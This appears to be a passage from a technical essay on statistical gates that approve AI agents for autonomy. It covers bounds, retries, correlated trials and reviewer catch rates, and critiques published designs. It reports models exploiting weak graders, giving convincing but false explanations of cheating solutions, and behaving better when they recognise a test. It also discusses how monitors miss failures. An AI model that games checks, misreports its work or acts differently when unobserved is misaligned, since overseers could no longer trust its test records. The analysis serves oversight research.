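The average likelihood ratio also contains a prior, but only over rates above the required one. After 59 clean trials, the record favours rates above 95% by 393 to 1 over the average lower rate, because a uniform prior includes many agents with very low success rates, which 59 successes easily rule out. The record favours the higher rates by only 6.6 to 1 over a rate of exactly 95%. A gate that requires 20 to 1 in this second comparison doesn't depend on how many candidates fall just short of the required rate. If the prior over the higher rates is wrong, good agents take longer to pass.

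### Many agents and repeated attempts

An operator often tests several agents, or several skills of one agent, at once. If 20 skills are all exactly at the required rate and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false approval is 64%. A 5% chance for each skill may be acceptable if each can damage only its own task. If one bad skill could compromise the whole system, the operator can divide α by 20, which raises the required number of trials without a failure from 59 to 117. For 1,000 skills the number is 194, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills. The same correction is appropriate when a developer submits 20 versions of an agent and deploys whichever passes. *AnyRank* (2026) extends such corrections to sequential tests that rank several robot policies.

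Retries are harder to notice. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% fails the 59-trial test, and its developer rewords the prompt without improving the agent and starts again. The chance that the agent has passed is 9.5% after two attempts and 50% after 14. The attempts are short, averaging 19 trials, because each ends at the first failure. A gate that resets its count after every failure and requires 59 successes in a row automatically allows unlimited retries. The 95% agent will pass it after about 390 trials on average, and even a 90% agent will pass after about 5,000.

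Agents that modify themselves make hundreds of such attempts. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, studied small language models that repeatedly revise their own instructions and keep a change if the score on 40 test questions goes up. When no real improvement was available, the models adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were no better than what they replaced. ZayxShawn's remedy, a betting test on the questions that only one of the two versions gets right, let through almost no useless changes. The test multiplies a running total by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses, so eight straight wins are enough to reach the threshold of 20.

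The 5% limit in *PACE* applies to each change, not to the whole run, so 300 useless proposals could lead to 15 false acceptances. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds but dropped it because it sometimes missed the real improvement. The method in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) instead admits changes against a fixed error budget.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gate can limit its total error across all rounds with relatively few tests. In each round, the method compares a batch of candidates with the current program and divides that round's permitted error among them. Each round's share of α is proportional to 1/ρ², where ρ is the round number, so the total stays below 5% however many rounds follow. In six recorded series of self-revisions, the method made no wrong decisions while running 19.4% of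 the possible tests. A common shortcut is to accept the first candidate that beats the current program on three tasks without doing worse on a few control tasks. This shortcut accepted an unqualified candidate in 57.8% of runs, and larger samples of 10 and 30 tasks raised the rate to 78.6% and 77.1%.

An approval gate can treat retries the same way. If attempt k gets a share of α proportional to 1/k², the agent needs 69 trials without a failure on the first attempt, 96 on the second and 111 on the third. Alternatively, the gate can keep old failures on the record unless the developer shows that the agent has changed. For permissions that could do serious harm, limiting the total chance of false approval across all attempts is worth the extra trials, because one false approval can cause that harm.

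## When do the trials themselves mislead?

After 59 clean trials, the 95% lower bound is 0.950 under Clopper–Pearson and 0.957 under the moment-matched normal approximation. Either bound is reliable only if the trials are independent, reviewers scored them correctly, and they resemble the work the agent will do after approval. If any of these conditions fails, the bound can be wrong by far more than the 0.007 difference between the two methods.

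### Repeated and related tasks

Suppose the 59 trials come from only ten tasks, such as ten kinds of customer request, each tried about six times. An agent that can do a task will probably succeed at it every time, so the sixth success on the same task adds less information than the first. The correlation ρ between two trials of the same task measures how much their results overlap. It is 0 if one result gives no information about the other, and 1 if the two are always the same.

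For a group of m trials, each with variance v, the variance of the number of successes is

m·v + m(m − 1)·ρ·v = m·v·[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first term comes from the trials themselves and the second from the pairs they form. With independent trials only the first term remains, so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of trials n by it gives the effective sample size:

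n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 59 trials on ten tasks, m averages 5.9. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3.45 and the 59 trials count as about 17 independent ones. Replacing 59 with 17.1 in the Clopper–Pearson formula lowers the bound from 0.950 to 0.839.

| Correlation ρ | Effective trials | 95% lower bound | Chance that an agent at exactly 95% has a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0.950 | 4.8% |
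| 0.037 | 50 | 0.942 | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.927 | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.839 | 29% |
| 0.74 | 13 | 0.791 | 43% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.741 | 60% |

The last column assumes that each task has its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the agent's overall rate. Under this model, the effective sample size gives a bound that is somewhat too low when there are no failures, because it matches the variance of the results rather than the probability of seeing no failures. Solving the model directly for ρ = 0.5 raises the bound from 0.839 to 0.881, which is still about ten times as far from 0.950 as the normal approximation is.

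More repeats of the same tasks help little. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 20 for ten tasks, so by this formula ten tasks can never supply the 59 effective trials the gate requires. The operator needs either 44 tasks with two trials each, for 88 trials in total, or 59 tasks with one trial each.

The correction is unnecessary if the agent will only do these ten tasks, in the same proportions as in the test. The chance of seeing no failures is then the product of the ten tasks' success rates, each raised to the number of trials on that task. This product is at most the overall success rate raised to the power 59, by the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, so the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound holds. Correlation matters when the ten tasks represent many others that the agent has not been tested on.

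### Where the correlation has to come from

A record with no failures is consistent with a very good agent whose trials are independent, but also with a mediocre agent whose trials are strongly correlated. Estimating the correlation ρ requires comparing how much results vary between tasks with how much they vary within tasks, so it can't be estimated from a record in which every result is the same.

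The usual corrections therefore have no effect when every trial succeeds. Liu and Kott describe the standard method for surveys with complicated sampling, which estimates the effective sample size as p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the estimated variance of p̂ and puts the result into the Clopper–Pearson, Wilson or another formula. When every trial succeeds, this estimate is zero divided by zero. Liu and Kott follow earlier practice and keep the original n, so the bound is not corrected. The clustered standard error, a common choice for benchmarks with several questions about one text, is also zero in this case. It is calculated by adding up products of the answers' deviations from the average score, and every deviation is zero when every answer is right.

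Bowyer and colleagues tested interval methods on simulated clusters of questions. They drew an overall success rate, then a rate for each cluster, then the answers. The ordinary Wald interval and the one with clustered standard errors both fell short of their stated coverage with little data. Only a Bayesian model that includes the clusters reached its stated coverage at every sample size. It draws many combinations of overall rate and correlation from a prior, and weights each by the probability of the observed results.

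As in the experiment with independent questions, the true values came from the Bayesian model's own prior, which here also covers the correlation ρ, with a median of 0.59. For 59 clean trials on ten tasks, the model gives a lower bound of about 0.835, but an operator who expected weaker correlation would get a higher bound from the same trials. Making the assumption about correlation explicit is an improvement, but it can't replace evidence about ρ.

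Earlier data can provide such evidence. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether a pilot study or past results can predict how much precision an evaluation loses by drawing its problems from few sources. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, creates variants of school mathematics problems by filling templates with different names and numbers. For the small language model tested, ρ between variants of the same template was 0.74. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten.

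Intervals that assumed independence stayed about the same width while the real spread more than tripled, and coverage of the 95% interval fell from 99% to 51%. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other questions, restored coverage on the concentrated tests to at least 93%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself gave only 85% coverage with ten templates.

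Correlation was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. There ρ was typically 0.037, and much of that reflected differences in difficulty. In the table above, even this value lowers the bound by 0.009, slightly more than the gap between the normal and exact bounds. A default value for ρ would be a poor guide, because a gate whose trials share a template needs a much larger correction than one whose trials share a code base.

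Qiu found that results from three earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system nearly as well as results from ten. An operator who has records of previous agents on the same tasks can therefore estimate the correlation ρ with little extra work. The estimate is less certain for a particular agent, since ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across most of the SWE-bench systems. Those systems solved between 10% and 90% of the tasks, and ρ may differ for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time or more.

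The operator also has to choose the right groups. On a third benchmark, Qiu grouped problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40, which calls for a large correction if the mix of subjects and levels varies between tests. The extra variance came from that variation and disappeared when every test had the same mix. If a gate fixes the share of each type of task in advance, the operator should therefore estimate ρ among tasks of the same type.

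### Failures that reviewers miss

If reviewers catch a share c of failures and the true failure rate is q, they record failures at a rate of cq. After 59 trials with no recorded failures, the upper limit on cq is 5%, so the upper limit on q is 5% divided by c.

| Share of failures caught | 95% upper limit on the failure rate after 59 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a limit of 5% | Chance that an agent at exactly 95% passes 59 trials |
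|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 59 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 66 | 6.6% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 85 | 12% |
| 50% | 9.9% | 119 | 22% |
| 20% | 25% | 299 | 55% |

For this record, using the moment-matched bound instead of Clopper–Pearson causes as much error as missing 13% of failures. At 99.9% confidence, after a long record with no failures, it causes as much error as missing 41%.

Missed failures and correlated trials can occur together. If the 59 trials come from ten tasks with ρ = 0.5 and reviewers catch each failure independently with probability 0.5, the limit on the failure rate is about 20%, compared with 16% from the correlation alone and 10% from the missed failures alone.

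The operator can measure c by planting known failures among the actions under review, but a small number of them gives only a loose bound. If reviewers catch nine out of ten planted failures, the operator can be 97.5% confident only that they catch at least 55% of failures. The 59 clean trials give an upper limit of 6.1% on the visible failure rate, also at 97.5% confidence. Dividing 6.1% by 55% gives an upper limit of 10.9% on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence because the 2.5% error rates of the two limits add up to 5%. If reviewers catch all of 50 planted failures, the same calculation gives 6.5%.

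The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar check on an automated monitor that looks for cheating in its evaluations. AISI estimated how many cases the monitor misses by running it on examples that people had already found, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower limits on the number of attempts. Planted or known examples may be easier to catch than the rest, which would make the estimate of c too high.

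Some failures go uncounted because nobody looks at the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for incidents where the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then ran a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about the total, but finding all four known incidents shows only, at 95% confidence, that the search catches more than 47% of such incidents.

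A human reviewer can also overrule a correct automated grader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a grader that marked some solutions by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, as cheating. On a quick reading, the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice suspected a bug in the grader. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code in a way that mattered. A reviewer who read the explanations without checking the code would have recorded these solutions as successes.

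The catch rate may also change during a test. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of failures in the first 20 trials but, after a long run of correct actions, only 30% in the remaining 39. The average catch rate is 50%, and an agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% passes 22% of the time. Planted failures measure this drop only if the operator spreads them over the whole test.

A reviewer or monitor that marks correct actions as failures makes an agent look less reliable than it is. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct actions, a perfect agent has only a 30% chance of finishing 59 trials with no recorded failures. Tuning a monitor to catch more failures usually makes it reject more correct actions too, which is another reason to plan a test that allows a few failures.

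### Tasks and models that change after the test

A test record measures an agent's reliability only on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose an agent fails 1% of routine tasks and 20% of hard ones. If one test task in ten is hard, its overall failure rate is 2.9%, and it should pass a gate that requires a 95% success rate. If half of its tasks after approval are hard, its failure rate rises to 10.5%, even though the agent has not changed. The operator could not have foreseen the increase by choosing a different bound.

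The operator can still calculate a worst case. If no type of task is more than w times as common after approval as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of w. In this example, hard tasks become five times as common, so 59 trials without a failure support a limit of 25% instead of 5%. The trials set no limit on the failure rate for types of task absent from the test. If such tasks make up a tenth of the new work and the rest is unchanged, the overall failure rate could be as high as 14.5%.

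Careless sampling can shift the mix of tasks in a sample even when the tasks available stay the same. In Qiu's study of SWE-bench, choosing repositories with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained, lowered the average score by three to four percentage points. Adjusting for difficulty removed most of the error. A wider interval would not have corrected this bias, because it allows only for random variation.

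A model update also weakens the old record, as a software update does for self-driving cars. peralice compared Anthropic's models on tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively concludes that it lies and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 behaved better mainly in tests that it could recognise.

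### Models that suspect a test

The same author added one sentence to the start of a task, saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The test used one sentence and one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If a similar fivefold difference applied to an agent's failures, 59 trials without a failure in a setting the agent recognised as a test would support an upper limit of about 24% on its failure rate elsewhere.

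Models now often consider whether they are being evaluated even without such a sentence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

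Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 examined the model's internal activity to try to distinguish cases where it only considered that it might be in a test from cases where it acted on that possibility. In 43% of transcripts, the audit found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the published results give little indication of how large the influence was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

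It is not obvious whether trials overstate or understate an agent's success rate in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a correct or incorrect objective for the evaluation shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the objective.

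Artificial tests can therefore cause a gate to hold back a good agent as well as pass a bad one. An agent that misunderstands the purpose of a test may fail it but succeed in normal work, while one that understands the purpose may pass the test but fail in normal work. A correction that only makes the gate stricter, such as a higher confidence level, addresses only the second case.

Using real tasks for the trials removes many, but not all, of the cues that an agent could use to tell the trials from later work. A person still checks every action before approval, and nobody does afterwards. An agent that can detect this difference may behave differently after approval, but its record contains only reviewed trials. More of these trials give a tighter limit on its failure rate under review, but no information about the ratio between that rate and its failure rate without review. Measuring that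 ratio requires checking actions that the agent took on its own.

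## Which bounds do published gates use?

Some recent designs, such as Taneja and Weber's gate for agent commands, use an exact bound. Others compare an observed rate or a score with a fixed limit, without accounting for chance. The two approaches differ most when the record is short.

### An exact quantile for learned safety policies

*LiSA* applies its gate to safety policies, not to actions. The system leaves a guardrail model unchanged and gives it a memory of short written policies, which a second model derives from mistakes that users report. One policy allows people in confidential roles to share general or public information. When a new request resembles a stored policy, the system supplies that policy to the guardrail model only if the policy's record is good enough.

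A policy's score is the 5% quantile of Beta(1 + s, 1 + c), where s is the number of cases that support it and c is the number that contradict it. The gate requires a score of at least 0.55. Four supporting cases and no contradictions give 0.549, so a policy with no contradictions needs five supporting cases. It needs seven with one contradiction, nine with two and eleven with three. The policy on public information had 170 supporting cases and 2 contradictions, for a score of 0.964.

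Five clean supports are weak evidence, because a policy that gives the right answer 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting five in a row right. The paper recommends 0.55 only as a starting point, which operators should adjust according to how much harm wrong permissions and wrong refusals would do. Operators can also set separate thresholds for policies that allow requests and policies that refuse them. An operator who worried more about wrong permissions could raise the threshold for policies that allow requests to 0.9, which would require 28 clean supports. But the experiments used 0.55 for both, and the paper does not claim to show that separate thresholds control the balance between the two errors.

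The experiments simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. After each day, the system learned from the cases it had got wrong. The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the "allow" and "refuse" decisions. When all the reports were correct, removing the gate hardly changed the average score (0.959 instead of 0.962) but nearly doubled its standard deviation between runs. The gate mattered more when the researchers reversed the label on 20% of the reports:

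| Condition for using a stored policy | Macro-F1 with 20% wrong reports |
|---|---|
| None | 0.854 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.883 |
| 5% quantile of the Beta posterior | 0.917 |

The experiment is evidence that a lower bound can work better than an observed rate in the same gate, but it did not include a normal approximation.

However, some of the supports are not independent tests. At the end of each day, the second model writes up to three policies from all the mistakes reported that day, and those reports become each policy's initial record. If five reports all have the label that a policy recommends, the policy starts with five clean supports. It can then pass the gate before the guardrail model has applied it to any new case. Starting each policy at zero would make the quantile a better guide to its accuracy on future requests.

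### Approving landing controllers

*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proposes a gate for controllers that learn to land a simulated aircraft. A landing succeeds if the position, speed and pitch at touchdown are all within set limits and both legs touch the ground. The gate starts from a uniform prior and approves a controller once the posterior probability that its success rate is at least 95% reaches 95%. It rejects the controller if that probability falls to 5%. The gate checks the probability after every simulated landing from the 30th to the 100th.

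Jiang and Yang tested 12 snapshots from two training methods, PPO and SAC. The gate rejected nine within 32 landings, approved one and left two undecided after 100. A rule that only compared the observed success rate with 95% would have approved two snapshots, the one the gate approved, which had a 99% success rate, and another with a rate of about 96%. The posterior probability that the second snapshot met the requirement was only 57%.

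Jiang and Yang contrast their method with "conventional lower-confidence-bound acceptance rules", but a posterior probability and a posterior quantile give the same decision, as an earlier section showed. For 99 successes in 100 landings, the probability of meeting the requirement is 96.4% and the 5% quantile is 0.954, so the controller passes either way. In their experiments, the method did better than the observed success rate, but they did not compare it with a lower bound.

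Under the stated settings, a controller with no failures passes at landing 58, and one with a single early failure passes at landing 92. A controller with two failures would need 123 landings, more than the test allows. Jiang and Yang report that the successful controller passed at landing 74, but the stated settings and this stopping point can't both be right. With no failures, the test would have ended 16 landings earlier, and with one failure, the probability at landing 74 is only 89%.

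Repeated checks raise the error rate here too. A controller with a true success rate of exactly 95% has a 7.8% chance of approval within 100 landings. If all 12 snapshots had that rate, the gate would have a 62% chance of approving at least one. The gate can also reject a good controller early, because four failures in the first 30 landings are enough. A controller at exactly 95% has a 6% chance of failing that often. Jiang and Yang leave measuring the gate's error rates over repeated simulations to future work.

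### Certificates for new tasks

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with the problem of related trials. It certifies a policy that has to perform many tasks, such as crossing bridges with different chances of slipping. The certificate gives a lower bound on the share of new tasks in which the policy's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. An operator could use it as a gate by requiring, for example, that the policy reach a 95% success rate in at least 90% of new tasks.

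The first of the calculation's two steps computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each tested task from repeated runs of that task. Schnitzer and colleagues choose this bound because its coverage holds for any number of runs, whereas the Wald interval's coverage can fall below the stated level. Their experiments use a confidence level of 99.99% for each task, so a task needs 180 runs without a failure to reach a lower bound of 95% on its success rate. Twenty such runs would give a bound of only 63%.

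The second step counts the tasks whose bounds reach the threshold and infers what share of new tasks the certificate covers. It must allow for errors in the first step, since even at 99.99% confidence a few of the bounds may be too high. If all 200 of 200 tested tasks reach the threshold, the certificate covers about 93% of new tasks at 99% confidence. It would cover 97.7% if the true success rates of the tested tasks were known exactly.

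If only ten tasks are tested and all of them reach the threshold, the certificate covers just 37% of new tasks at the same confidence levels. Stricter bounds for the individual tasks could raise this to just under 50%, but more runs of the same ten tasks could not raise it further.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in a grid world, a navigation environment and two simulations of walking and running. They compared the certificates with estimates from ten million runs per environment, and no certificate was too optimistic. The walking and running simulations produce numerical scores instead of successes and failures, so the method used a different bound for them. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend running each test task once if an operator wants a guarantee about a single future run of a new task, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

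### A bound in the theory but not in the gate

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, try to stop an agent from learning bad lessons. After completing a task, their agent proposes a rule for similar tasks, such as "select round-trip mode before searching for a return flight." The system tries the rule temporarily and stores it only if it passes three tests. By default, the rule must raise the average score on eight similar tasks by at least three percentage points and fail on no more than 5% of 16 tasks chosen to expose its weaknesses. It also must not lower the average score on 16 previously solved tasks by more than one point.

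The paper's theory uses confidence bounds for all three tests. For the failure rate, the bound comes from relative entropy, which measures how badly an assumed rate q fits an observed rate p:

kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For one candidate rule tested on n tasks, the upper limit is the largest q for which

n · kl(p, q) ≤ ln((n + 1)/α).

With no failures, p is 0 and kl(0, q) is −ln(1 − q), so the limit becomes

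1 − (α/(n + 1))^(1/n).

Without the factor n + 1, this would be the Clopper–Pearson limit. The factor makes the bound much stricter. At 95% confidence, 16 tasks without a failure give an upper limit of 30.5%, compared with 17.1% under Clopper–Pearson. Showing a failure rate below 5% would take 158 tasks without a failure instead of 59.

The gate in the experiments compares the observed failure rate with 5% instead of using this bound. One failure in 16 tasks is 6.25%, so a rule passes only if it has no failures. A rule that fails on 10% of such tasks passes 19% of the time, and one that fails on 5% passes 44% of the time.

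These calculations treat the 16 tasks as a random sample, but the system chooses difficult ones. A rule's failure rate may therefore be much lower in ordinary use, though the theory gives no way to convert one rate into the other. In the main experiments, 3.6% of the stored rules later proved harmful on tasks the gate had not used, compared with 10.6% without the tasks designed to expose weaknesses. Well-chosen tests can therefore make a gate useful even when there are too few of them for a strong bound.

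A rule can also get a second attempt. Under one rule, the agent edited an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule", and the rule failed on 3 of the 16 tasks. The system narrowed the rule to cases with exactly one matching event and tested it again without a failure. The change was sensible, but the theory still requires fresh tasks for the final test.

### Correction rates and human approval

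*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), by the same researchers as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, describes a different gate that uses no confidence bound. The agent earns autonomy separately for each skill, and a person reviews its outputs in batches. To pass the gate, the share of outputs that needed correction must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the system has a validated quality score, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person must then authorize the promotion.

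The rule as written requires the correction rate to fall, so an agent that never needs correction never qualifies for promotion. The rule can also favour worse agents. Weber and Taneja do not specify a batch size or a limit, but with batches of 20 outputs and a limit of 5%, an agent that is steadily right 90% of the time meets both conditions in 27% of checks, while one that is steadily right 99% of the time meets them in only 15%. The worse agent has more bad batches, so a later lucky batch is more likely to count as an improvement.

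The person making the decision may correct such errors, but they need to know that the correction rate can mislead in this way. Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully. They recommend monitoring the reviewers and occasionally planting known errors. Withdrawal is automatic if the correction rate rises too far.

### Scores and autonomy tiers

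*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a design that scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Agents start with permission only to read and list data. In the highest of four tiers, for scores from 91 to 100, they have full access and people review their actions only afterwards.

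To reach the top tier, an agent must score 96 and stay above that level for a whole window of 50 actions. It loses the tier if its score drops below 91. The waiting period makes a lucky promotion less likely, but neither threshold is adjusted for the uncertainty of a score from 50 actions. If the score were simply the success rate, 96 would mean 48 successes in 50 trials, for which the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at 95% confidence is 87.9%.

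Averaging several measures creates a larger problem. If each measure runs from 0 to 100 and all the others are perfect, an agent with 84% accuracy scores 96. After promotion, it can keep full access until its accuracy falls below 64%. Safety has a separate minimum, so a high average can't hide a serious safety problem. Accuracy has no separate minimum, and an operator who adopts this design should add one.

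In AWS's design, rules outside the agent block forbidden actions whatever its score, and a single unauthorised action in adversarial testing stops a new version from being released. AWS also includes test cases in live traffic and knows the correct behaviour for each. These can show how an agent behaves after approval, but only if it can't recognise them as tests.

### An average and a separate measure of uncertainty

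Schachter, in *Earned Autonomy*, describes a system for the author's own AI agents, which handle tasks such as support tickets and expense reports. Each agent has a Beta distribution for each type of task, starting from a uniform prior. An approval counts as one success and a rejection as two failures. An agent can act without asking if its posterior mean is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty is at most 0.15. The uncertainty is

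2/(n + 2),

where n is the number of counted successes and failures. A clean record satisfies the first condition after 5 approvals and the second after 12.

Twelve clean approvals show only that the success rate is at least about 78% at 95% confidence, and an agent with a true rate of 85% has a 14% chance of achieving them. Showing a rate of at least 85% at that confidence level would take 18 clean approvals if the gate used the exact posterior quantile. The two conditions are still much better than the posterior mean alone. Even when both are met, a further check can hold back a high-stakes action.

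Schachter also describes a system that missed failures. It first counted every approval as a full success, even when the user had rewritten much of the agent's draft, so agents gained autonomy for mediocre work. The revised system gives less credit the more text the user changed, and counts an almost complete rewrite as half a failure. It also gives older evidence less weight when an agent has been inactive for more than a week. Schachter reports that this discounting helped to withdraw one agent's autonomy within two weeks of a model update that made its emails worse.

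### Stages set by a count of cases

A safeguard can also depend on the number of cases alone. Suppose an AI prescribes treatments for a mild skin condition, and a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions after they are made, and from then on they check only a weekly sample.

These stages are counts of patients, not bounds on an error rate. The bound each stage implies depends on how many errors the physicians find. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 3.0% after 100 independent decisions without an error, and 0.6% after 500. With three errors in the first 100, the limit would be 7.6%.

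A limit of 3% may be acceptable if the AI can choose only from a short list of mild treatments, since physicians continue to review every decision until the 500th patient. The same counts would be weak evidence for a drug with rare but severe side effects.

### Does any of these gates use the normal approximation?

None of the gates described here subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean of a Beta posterior. Schachter's gate comes closest, but it compares the mean and the uncertainty with separate limits. An appendix to *LiSA* uses a normal approximation to explain why the Beta quantile needs less evidence than a simpler bound when a policy is nearly always right, but *LiSA*'s gate uses the exact quantile.

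The approximation would have changed the number of clean trials needed in the designs that use a bound. The table shows this number for each design, with its own bound and with the moment-matched normal bound from a uniform prior.

| Design | Required success rate | Confidence level | Clean trials with its own bound | Clean trials with the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LiSA* | 55% | 95% | 5 | 4 |
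| Jiang and Yang | 95% | 95% | 58 | 51 |
| Tang and colleagues, theory only | 95% | 95% | 158 | 51 |
| Schnitzer and colleagues, one task | 95% | 99.99% | 180 | 92 |

In Schnitzer and colleagues' method, the normal approximation would almost halve the number of runs for a single task. After a long clean record, the approximation's actual error rate would be about 0.9%, roughly 90 times the stated 0.01%. The effect on *LiSA* would be small but consistent, since policies with one, two or three contradictions would also pass one support too early.

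We can't tell from a handful of published designs how common the shortcut is in private code, where a programmer could easily copy it from a guide to ranking comments. In the published designs, a more common weakness is making no allowance for chance. The gate that Tang and colleagues ran, the tiers at AWS and the correction rates of Weber and Taneja would all be more cautious when the record is short if they used even the normal approximation.
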